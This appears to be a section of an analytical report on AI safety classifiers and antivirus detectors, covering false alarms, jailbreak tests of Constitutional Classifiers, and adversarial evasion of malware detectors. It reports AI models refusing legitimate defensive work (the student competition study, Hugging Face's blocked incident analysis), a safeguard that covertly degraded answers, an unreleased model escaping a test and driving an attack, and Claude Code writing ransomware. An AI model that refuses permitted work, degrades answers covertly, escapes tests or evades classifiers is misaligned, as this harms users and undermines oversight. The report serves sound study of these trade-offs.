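The displacement argument is weaker when the attacker's alternatives are worse. An attacker who has to use a less capable model may take longer, make more mistakes or give up. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. For biology, it says Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else. If so, blocking harmful biology requests would prevent much more harm than blocking requests to find simple software flaws.

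Anthropic has a less capable Claude model answer blocked requests. This justifies a lower threshold, because a false alarm does less harm when the user still gets an answer. But an attacker may get the less capable model's help too, so blocking may withhold only the extra help the more capable model would have given.

### Anthropic's safety margin

The safety margin applies the cost rule by blocking requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic says a request has to look "very clearly safe" to avoid triggering the classifiers. The company can widen or narrow the margin by moving the boundary between what it blocks and what it allows.

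Besides reducing misses, the margin gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary unblocks requests in the margin, which are unlikely to do harm, while the classifiers still block the dangerous ones. Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor ones of this kind.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The underlying model had unusually strong hacking abilities, and the company wanted to make its other abilities widely available without waiting for a more precise classifier. It expected the extra false alarms to frustrate users.

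Anthropic has not published the share of harmless code requests that fall within the margin. At launch, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags. It also covers classifiers for biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), so it does not show how often the cybersecurity classifiers alone stopped a session.

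A classifier's trigger rate per session can also be much higher than its rate per request. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of triggering the classifier, about 4.9% of sessions with 100 requests would trigger it at least once.

Outside tests give some idea of how broad the early safeguards were. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have affected more than a third of the questions. This test measured the science safeguards on difficult questions, and ordinary coding work would give a different result.

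Anthropic later announced that in August it had cut biology-related switches to the less capable model by about 85% in its own tests. It did this by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then generating new training data and retraining. Raising the threshold alone would also have reduced false alarms, but it would have caused more misses, which a better classifier can avoid.

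Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic still chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model has stronger hacking abilities. Fable 5.1's safeguards caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Nobody outside the company can calculate a false-alarm rate from the 60% reduction without the starting rate.

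### A cheap filter and a slower judge

A developer can also reduce errors by using more computing power on doubtful cases. In two-stage classification, a fast filter checks every request and sends the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. The filter's threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage only adds some extra computing.

With the million requests from the earlier example, it could work like this:

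1. The filter flags 99 of the 100 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. It sends about 50,100 requests to the judge and passes the rest.
2. Among the requests that reach the judge, about one in 500 is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 originally.
3. The judge flags 96% of the harmful requests it receives and 2% of the harmless ones, which gives 95 correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms.

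Together, the two stages have a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A judge with a 2% false-alarm rate would have raised about 20,000 false alarms if it had checked all the traffic. But the judge cannot catch a harmful request that the filter lets through, so the filter needs very high recall. The two stages should also make different mistakes. If both stages tend to flag the same harmless requests, the judge will remove fewer of the filter's false alarms than this example assumes.

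The saving depends on how much the filter costs to run and how many requests it sends on to the judge. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a filter at Anthropic that cost about a third as much to run as the judge and sent on about 10% of traffic. The total cost was therefore about 43% of the cost of running the judge on all traffic. The filter accounted for roughly three quarters of that total, so any large further saving had to come from a cheaper filter.

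They found one in a linear probe. As a language model writes an answer, it produces internal numbers called activations. The probe calculates a weighted sum of these and converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

A probe that scores an answer as the model writes it has many chances to raise a false alarm. The researchers therefore trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens (words or parts of words), so that one odd token would not cause a whole answer to be flagged. When the probe sends a case to the judge, the system combines both scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. The combination worked better than the judge alone, partly because the probe's and judge's errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

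### Results from the Constitutional Classifiers

The system with the probe belongs to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers series. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which a language model uses to generate training examples. The published tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not malicious code.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two main versions of a safeguard. The researchers offered people up to $15,000 to get past the first, a prototype, and obtain detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which would have made it unusable as a product.

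The later version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The researchers set its thresholds by limiting false alarms on several sets of prompts and then choosing the settings with the highest recall, much as malware researchers do. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype, so they are not evidence that this more practical version was equally hard to defeat.

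Cunningham and colleagues compared four newer systems. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
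| One classifier that reads the output together with the request | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap filter, then judge | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then judge and probe together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest result is that the system with the probe used about a fortieth as much computation as the single classifier. For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the judge, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the cases sent to the judge.

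This refusal rate also limits the possible base rate of harmful queries. At most one query in 2,000 was both harmful and flagged. If the system's recall on real traffic was 95%, at most about 0.053% of queries were harmful in the way it was built to detect. The true share could be far lower, since some or most of the refusals may have been false alarms.

The paper contrasts the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the two-stage design explains little of the difference. In the newer comparison, the separate input and output classifiers refused only 0.073%, and two of the other systems refused less than the final system.

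The jailbreak evidence is also less decisive than the table's order suggests. People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious jailbreak. A second would have doubled its rate and made it look worse than the two systems above it. No jailbreak in that test got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model gives. The same was true of the system with the lightweight filter in the main test, but experts working separately did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

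These refusal rates may not carry over to code requests, because few ordinary users ask about anything that resembles nerve agents or weapons-grade uranium. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI can use a first-stage filter that checks only whether a conversation is about biology. On a service for programmers, a filter that checked for code would send nearly everything to the judge, and one that checked for security topics would send it a lot of routine defensive work.

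A classifier meant to detect content about weapons of mass destruction can also interrupt programmers. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns that the filters may react to the long strings of letters and digits that identify saved versions of code, because these can resemble a hidden message.

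## What false alarms cost and how to limit the damage

On 21 April 2010, a routine update from the antivirus company McAfee caused its scanner to wrongly flag svchost.exe as a virus. Windows uses this file to run many background services, including some that handle networking. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the scanner quarantined or deleted the file, and many of these computers then lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly.

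McAfee said that the update affected fewer than 0.5% of its business customers, but one customer could have thousands of computers. The University of Michigan's health system and medical school reported trouble on about 8,000 of their 25,000 computers, and hospitals in Rhode Island postponed some non-urgent operations.

McAfee blamed a recent change in how it tested updates. Its tests had not covered the combination of Service Pack 3 and the current version of its business scanner. The company withdrew the update within hours and issued a corrected one, but computers with no network connection could not download it, so technicians had to restore the file by hand on each one.

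Other companies have made similar mistakes. In May 2007, Symantec's scanner removed two system files from the simplified Chinese version of Windows XP, and affected computers could no longer start. In April 2017, Webroot's product flagged legitimate Windows files for 13 minutes before the company withdrew the faulty rule, and customers had to recover the quarantined files.

In each case, the scanner was wrong about only a few files, so its false-alarm rate would have barely changed. The damage was large because so many computers relied on those files to run. A developer who assumes that every false alarm does the same average harm can therefore badly underestimate the worst ones.

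### Independent false-alarm tests

Two testing laboratories, AV-Comparatives in Austria and AV-TEST in Germany, regularly check antivirus products for false alarms. AV-Comparatives scans a large collection of clean files and publishes the number that each product flags. It also estimates how widely people use each flagged file, and it lowers the award of a product that raises too many false alarms. AV-TEST counts false alarms towards a "usability" score, which it weights equally with protection against malware.

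These tests discourage vendors from flagging more files just to catch more malware. They cannot predict a mistake like McAfee's, because a product that did well in March can receive a faulty update in April. No comparable regular test appears to exist for the safety classifiers on commercial AI models. Public benchmarks such as CyberSecEval test the models' own refusals and may not cover the separate classifiers.

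### When most alarms are false

Axelsson predicted in 1999 that security officers would learn to ignore alarms that were nearly always false. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack. The practitioners described working through large numbers of false alarms. The study was qualitative, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate.

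Many of the alarms that practitioners called false had correctly identified the activity the detector was built to find, but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator's routine work. Alahmadi and colleagues call these alarms "benign triggers". Detecting the same activity more accurately would not remove them. Analysts need to know more about the organisation, and the practitioners wanted alarms to come with an explanation and context.

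A penetration tester's request for an exploit can set off the same kind of false alarm in an AI classifier.

### Refusals in a student competition

The best public measurement of refusals in real defensive work comes from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 single-prompt conversations from the event, covering three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

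| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With stated authorisation, such as "blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without stated authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
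| Log analysis | 0% |

The most surprising result is that students who explained that they were defenders got more refusals, possibly because people attempting jailbreaks often give the same explanation. When the researchers used a language model to remove these statements of authorisation but keep the technical request, refusals on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison in the table, because the two groups of students compared there may have been asking for different things.

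The comparison of attack-related words has no such check. Campbell and colleagues describe the prompts without these words as equivalent in meaning, but most were different requests. The words were also a poor guide to which prompts the AI models refused. A statistical model that used only these words and statements of authorisation to predict refusals scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical summary of each prompt's overall meaning scored 0.83. The AI models were therefore probably not applying a simple list of forbidden words.

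Some of the groups were small. The published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained an attack-related word and that about ten of those also stated authorisation. The reported 50% refusal rate for prompts with both would be about five refusals.

The researchers also used keyword rules for annotation, to sort prompts into tasks, find statements of authorisation and identify refusals. To check the refusal labels, three of the researchers read 200 answers. The labels matched their majority verdict 80% of the time, but the rules marked 50% of the answers as refusals, compared with 35% for the researchers.

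Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't necessarily follow. In the full collection the rules marked only 12.2% of answers as refusals, so the 200 answers seem to have included an unusually large share of them. The published figures imply these counts:

| | People: refusal | People: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: refusal | 65 | 35 |
| Rules: not a refusal | 5 | 95 |

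The rules were wrong about 35% of the answers they marked as refusals and 5% of the others. If the same error rates held in the full collection, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out, and the corrected refusal rate would be 0.65 × 12.2% + 0.05 × 87.8%, or about 12.3%. The overall rate may therefore be about right, but many individual labels are wrong, so the rates for small groups are less certain.

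Some refusals were not clearly mistakes. In one example from the paper, a student training for a competition wanted a tool to try default passwords on every web application on a network. The purpose was legitimate, but Anthropic puts such password attacks in its high-risk dual-use category, which it now intends to block for unverified users.

The study is good evidence that models in 2024 refused a substantial amount of legitimate defensive work. Its rates do not apply to current models, and it did not measure the separate classifiers that now cause many of the complaints.

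### Complaints about Opus 4.7 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with stricter automatic checks. That month, Claude Code users filed more than 30 complaints on GitHub about blocks on apparently harmless work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. The blocked work included prompts in Russian and material for a cybersecurity course. On the forum of Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude and other models, a reply to the complaint *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* said there were many false alarms on legitimate code and suggested switching models.

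We can learn little about the false-alarm rate from thirty complaints, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many requests its classifiers judged that month. Most people who are blocked probably never report it, and some who do may have asked for something the company meant to block.

Individual accounts better show how a block affects someone's work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points in a programmer's work. The classifier blocked the request, possibly because attackers can misuse such scripts, but the question was about how a common tool works.

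Programmers made similar complaints about Claude Fable 5, released in June. it-daily's *False Positives* reports that developers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed particularly affected, and that words such as "security", "hook" and "unsafe" could trigger a block or a switch to a less capable model. "Unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in Rust, where it marks code that the language's usual memory checks do not fully cover. In one case, a developer had only asked the model to find unused lines of code.

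Silicon Canals reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, agreed that the safeguards were too strict, calling them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5* objects that this average means little to security professionals, for whom "that 5% is the job". CovertSwarm sells security testing, so it has an interest in looser limits, but its point about averages is sound. If 4% of sessions involved security work, the safeguards could trigger in every one of them and the overall rate could still be below 5%. Separate rates for security professionals, ordinary programmers and everyone else would show how often each group is affected, but Anthropic has not published them.

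### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The security team tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own computers. The team finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days, and did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

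The disclosure did not name the models that had blocked the work. According to Fortune (2026), a later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic had already listed log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow. If the classifiers blocked the log analysis, that went against Anthropic's own policy, but the models themselves may have refused.

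Hugging Face has not said how many requests failed or how much time it lost. Bianco, a researcher at the security company Cisco, writes in *The safety penalty* (2026) that the switch delayed the response, but gives no figure. Hugging Face had an unusually good alternative, since it specialises in openly available models and could run a large one at short notice. A hospital or a small business in the same position might have had to analyse the log by hand.

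Others used the case to argue against safeguards more generally. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do freely. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is built on open models, said that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them.

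The attack turned out to be poor evidence about what criminals use. OpenAI later said that a combination of its own models, including one not yet released, had driven it. According to Bianco, the unreleased model had escaped from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately removed its safeguards. The case still shows that safeguards can obstruct an urgent investigation, whoever the attacker was. But Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an emergency.

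### Was the cost worth accepting?

Anthropic says it accepted these drawbacks to release the model sooner. For most users, this is a good argument, because the improved biology classifier arrived about two months after launch and they would have waited that long for something they didn't need.

The argument also partly holds for security professionals. Their blocked requests go to a less capable Claude model, which is all they would have had if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back. But this helps only if that model does the work, and in Hugging Face's case, Opus refused much of it too.

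When a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to be lifted (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*). They argued that losing access would slow down the people who find and fix flaws. The letter suggests that defenders valued the models, but it is weaker evidence that they thought Fable 5 was worth having with its original limits, because it also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

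The need to release the model quickly explains why Anthropic blocked some harmless requests, but not why it had to block so many. Later versions suggest that it could eventually block far fewer. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all the blocks were in those two categories, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%).

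Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, it later provided the same protection without more than half of the earlier blocks, though it may not have known how to build the better classifier in June. The claim is hard to check because Anthropic has not published recall figures.

False alarms also hurt the developer. Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that those customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Users who move to a model with no safeguards may also escape monitoring that could have caught the few attackers among them.

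### Limiting the damage from antivirus errors

Antivirus companies try to prevent serious false alarms with allow-lists of known clean files that a scanner should leave alone. A list of the core files in every supported version of Windows would have protected against McAfee's mistake. In 2015, VirusTotal reported that a trial using a list of Microsoft's files had corrected more than 6,000 false alarms within about a week. Like reputation systems, allow-lists do little for a small developer's new program, and attackers can exploit them.

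Staged updates limit the number of people affected by a mistake that gets through. A security company sends an update to a small share of customers first and continues if it sees no trouble. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The cause was a software error, not a false alarm, but the update had reached customers all at once, as McAfee's had. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of those computers and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. The company has since introduced staged releases for this type of update. However, customers in the last stage wait longer for protection against new malware.

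Rollback withdraws a bad update and restores what it removed. CrowdStrike and Webroot both withdrew their updates quickly, after 78 and 13 minutes respectively. But a rollback cannot reach a computer that no longer starts or has lost its network connection, so someone has to repair it by hand.

Finally, software makers and users can report a false alarm. Microsoft, for example, has a website where developers can submit a file and ask its analysts to review the verdict. If an appeal succeeds, the vendor can correct the file's label on every customer's computer. Appeals are less useful when the software maker and the vendor disagree about what counts as unwanted software, as happened with Zango and Enigma. Vendors seldom publish how many appeals they receive, how many succeed or how long a decision takes.

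### Limiting the damage from AI classifiers

An AI developer can reverse a bad classifier update more easily than an antivirus company can. The classifier runs on the developer's own systems, so restoring the previous version takes effect for everyone, and there are no broken computers to repair. The developer can also test a classifier on real traffic without letting it block anything. Anthropic did this for a month with its probe-based system, which let it measure the refusal rate before the system blocked any answers.

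Correcting individual mistakes is harder. People word their requests differently, so allowing one blocked request does little for the next user. The developer has to work out what the wrongly blocked requests had in common and change the classifier's rules or training.

The remedies also differ in how much evidence there is that they work:

| Remedy | What developers have published |
|---|---|
| Telling users about a block | Descriptions of the notices, but no measure of their effect |
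| Fallback to a less capable model | How much less often it happens after an update, but not how often the second answer is good enough |
| Appeals and exemptions | Requirements and target times, but no approval rates or actual waiting times |
| Later review instead of a block | Descriptions and individual cases, but no comparison of errors with and without blocking |
| Retraining | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks for Fable 5 and about 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2, in Anthropic's own tests |

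It seems that users should at least be told when a safeguard affects their answers, but Fable 5 launched with one that made answers worse without telling the user when it detected certain work on developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

Anthropic, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms, but a user who doesn't know about a false alarm cannot appeal and may rely on the worse answer. Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, and said that developers who connect their own software to the model would also receive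 a reason for each refusal.

Sending a wrongly blocked request to a second model reduces the harm most when the task is easy enough for that model. Fable 5.2 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5. A programmer who wants an ordinary error fixed may hardly notice the change, but someone who chose Fable because the task was too hard for other models loses the benefit of using it. It would be useful to test both models on the same wrongly blocked tasks and compare how many each completes.

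People doing security work appeal mainly by applying for verified access. Helton's block notice linked to the form, and approval came a few days later. The exemption was meant to reduce false alarms, but it was followed by a clear miss when Claude Code wrote ransomware for Helton, even though the approval email said ransomware was still forbidden.

Other users object to having to apply at all. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the developer in Cornelißen's example complains about the wait, the identity check and the loss of data protections, with no guarantee of approval. Verification also covers the user's future work and does not reopen the blocked request. A quick review of that request may help someone with a single urgent problem more, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether to believe the user's explanation.

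With later review, the developer lets a doubtful request through and checks the account afterwards, so the user isn't interrupted. This suits requests where a single answer can do little harm, such as a request to scan a public website. It works poorly for ransomware, where blocking is better, because the attacker would already have the program by the time anyone checked.

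## Adversaries who change their code or their wording

Most of the errors described so far were unintentional. Attackers cause errors deliberately through evasion, which means changing a harmful file or request so that a classifier fails to flag it. Researchers have measured evasion of malware detectors for years. Far less is public about evasion of AI safety classifiers, and much of that comes from the companies that run them.

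### A changed program still has to work

Many ideas about fooling learned models come from image recognition. An attacker changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, yet enough that the model gives the wrong answer. The model works directly on the pixels, and the attacker can set each pixel to any value and still have an image.

Programs are harder for the attacker to work with. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between changing the numbers that a detector calculates from a program (the "feature space") and changing the program itself (the "problem space"). Suppose a detector calculates the numbers x from a malicious program, and would pass the program if those numbers changed by δ. The attacker usually cannot work backwards from x + δ to a program that runs. A real edit also introduces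 a further change, η, because new code needs supporting code, so the attacker ends up with x + δ + η. This further change can make the program look more or less harmful, and the attacker generally cannot calculate it in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that an attack must take into account:

| Constraint | For an image | For a program |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | Any pixel, within its normal range | Only edits that leave a valid program |
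| What must stay the same | What a person sees in it | What it does when it runs |
| Plausibility | The change is too small to notice | An analyst who opens the file sees nothing odd |
| Surviving clean-up | Compression and filtering | Tools that strip out redundant code |

In one respect, an attacker has more freedom with malware than with images. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that the victim never looks at a program's bytes, so the change doesn't have to be small as long as the malicious function still works. Defences borrowed from image recognition mostly assume small changes, so they are poorly suited to malware.

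*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) describes attacks on malware detectors as much more difficult than attacks in other domains for these reasons, but they are still practical. Pierazzi and colleagues tested Drebin, the Android detector from the *TESSERACT* studies, and a hardened version that spreads its decisions over more features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. Against both detectors, their automated tool produced an evasive version of every detected app that it could process without a software error, usually in under two minutes.

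The hardened detector also caught less malware before any attack, detecting 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test, compared with 5,330 for the ordinary detector. The researchers assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector, so a real attacker might succeed less often. They confirmed that the altered apps installed and started, but could not check every function.

### The 2019 bypass of Cylance

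In July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced that it had fooled CylancePROTECT, a commercial product that used a neural network to judge files. The attacker only had to make simple additions to the malware, not rewrite it. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports that Skylight claimed success with over 83% of 384 malicious files. Cylance put the rate at 50% in its own tests, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). At either rate, an attacker would not have to try many files before one worked.

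Skylight held back some details but gave the vendor no time to prepare a fix. Three days later, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) said the problem was "not a universal bypass as reported", because it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components and only in certain circumstances. By then the company had corrected the scoring on its own servers, and it planned to update the software on customers' computers within days.

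Cylance's fix added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, expected this to stop Skylight's method and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering, and advised customers not to rely on the patch alone. It based that judgement on attacks against image-recognition systems, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make evasion harder.

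### What robustness has cost

Researchers have since tried to build detectors that resist evasion from the start. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows detectors on the same files and attacked them with altered malware. Their robustness score is the share of altered files that a detector still catches, averaged over attacks of increasing size. A detector that catches every altered file scores 1.

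| Detector | F1 on ordinary files | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees using the EMBER measurements | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, a neural network that reads raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| BBDnn with a robustness guarantee (best overall of these versions) | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| MalConv, another network that reads raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18, which treats the file as a picture | 0.97 | 0.01 |

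An ordinary accuracy test would have shown little difference between these detectors. The detector that did best used measurements that malware experts had designed by hand. BBDnn may be weaker than its result suggests, because it reads only about the first 100 kilobytes of a file and some of the altered content probably fell outside that part.

The third row shows one of many "certifiable" detectors in the study. Such a detector typically judges many pieces or randomly altered copies of a file and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, the detector can guarantee that no change below a certain size would reverse the verdict. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, which malware authors are free to make. The certifiable detectors even had an easier test. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing, so the researchers reused files they had altered to fool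 other detectors.

Gimenez and colleagues base their guarantee on the kind of change instead of its size. They start from the observation that adding things to a finished program is easier than removing them without the source code. A detector then needs two properties:

1. None of the attacker's available changes can lower any of the measurements that the detector uses.
2. A higher measurement never lowers the detector's score.

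Together these mean that an attacker can only raise the score, so a malicious file above the threshold stays there however many changes the attacker makes. Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten in this form by suitably transforming its measurements. Measurements that qualify are hard to find. They hand-picked 40, compared with several thousand in EMBER, and the guarantee fails if attackers find a kind of change that the designers left out. They say that an earlier detector of this type had a large drop in detection, and report a limited drop for their own approach.

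Another method is to include altered malware in the training data. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) did this with a detector designed for regular updates. Without a defence, an attack that had to produce working Windows programs succeeded 13% of the time. Training on altered versions of recent malware reduced this to 5.1% and left the detection of ordinary malware about the same. Altering the older training files as well reduced it only to 3.2%, while detection of ordinary malware fell by 32–44% and training took about 77 times as much computing.

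The second attack changed only the numbers the detector takes as input and did not have to produce a program. It succeeded every time against the undefended detector. That fits the distinction between feature space and problem space, although it may also have helped that this attacker had full knowledge of the detector, which the other attacker lacked. Training against one attack gave no protection against the other, so a vendor that defends against the wrong one may gain very little.

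### Attackers who can test in private

If a scanner runs on customers' computers, an attacker can buy a copy, disconnect it from the internet and keep trying altered files until one passes. The vendor sees none of the failures. The attacks in *EXE-Bench* could use at most 500 tries per file, but an attacker with a private copy and no deadline could make many more.

Vendors have responded by combining several layers of detection, sending out updates quickly, and keeping part of the detector on their own servers. Google's CAMP, for example, kept its reputation records on servers instead of users' computers. An attacker who wants to test a file against those records has to contact the server, and the vendor can record the attempt.

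Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, measured the value of combining several layers of detection. Vendors keep their designs secret, so the researchers built their own scanner, which checks signatures first, then applies a static model, and finally judges a simulated run of the program. Signatures stopped about 75% of the altered files when the attacker ignored them, but only about 25% when the attacker knew and avoided them. The signature layer, though supposedly old-fashioned, was therefore very useful as long as the signatures stayed private.

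The most robust version of the scanner was the slowest, averaging four seconds or more per file, because it sent every file that the first two layers had not flagged to the simulated run. One much faster version caught about 96% of ordinary malware with a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but under attack its last layer stopped almost nothing that had got past the first two. The researchers had no effective way to attack the last layer, so even the slow version may be less robust than it looked.

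These defences carry over to a hosted AI model, which runs on the developer's servers, and some of them work better there:

| Defence | Malware scanner | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side checks | Protect only the part of the detector that the vendor keeps | Cover the whole system, so every attempt reaches the developer |
| Several layers | Signatures, learned models, behaviour, reputation | Trained refusals, classifiers, later review of accounts |
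| Fast updates | Have to reach each customer's computer | Apply to every user at once |

Anthropic relies on this visibility. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks. The company aims to make universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, very hard to find, so that only narrow jailbreaks are easy. The long human trials of its Constitutional Classifiers tested much the same idea for chemical and biological weapons.

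Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the model's restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that getting past the model's own refusals does not switch off the separate classifiers. The company also said that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Outsiders cannot easily check this because only Anthropic has the records.

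A developer who sees every attempt may still not recognise it as one. An attacker can spread attempts over many accounts, or divide a task into requests that each look harmless. The attacker also learns from a block that a particular wording failed. Attackers can also practise in private on another model and then try the results on the real target, as *EXE-Bench* did with detectors it could not attack directly. Fewer of those attempts may work, but the developer sees only the final ones.

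Wording is also easier to change than code, because an altered program must still run, while a reworded request only has to remain understandable to the model. The closest equivalent to the malware author's constraint is that the model's answer must still be useful to the attacker. Anthropic applied that test when it asked whether Pliny's examples gave real help towards an attack.

### The suspension of Fable 5

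Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, after doubling its safeguards staff in the previous month. Internal and external testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model", even after Anthropic changed one of them in response to complaints.

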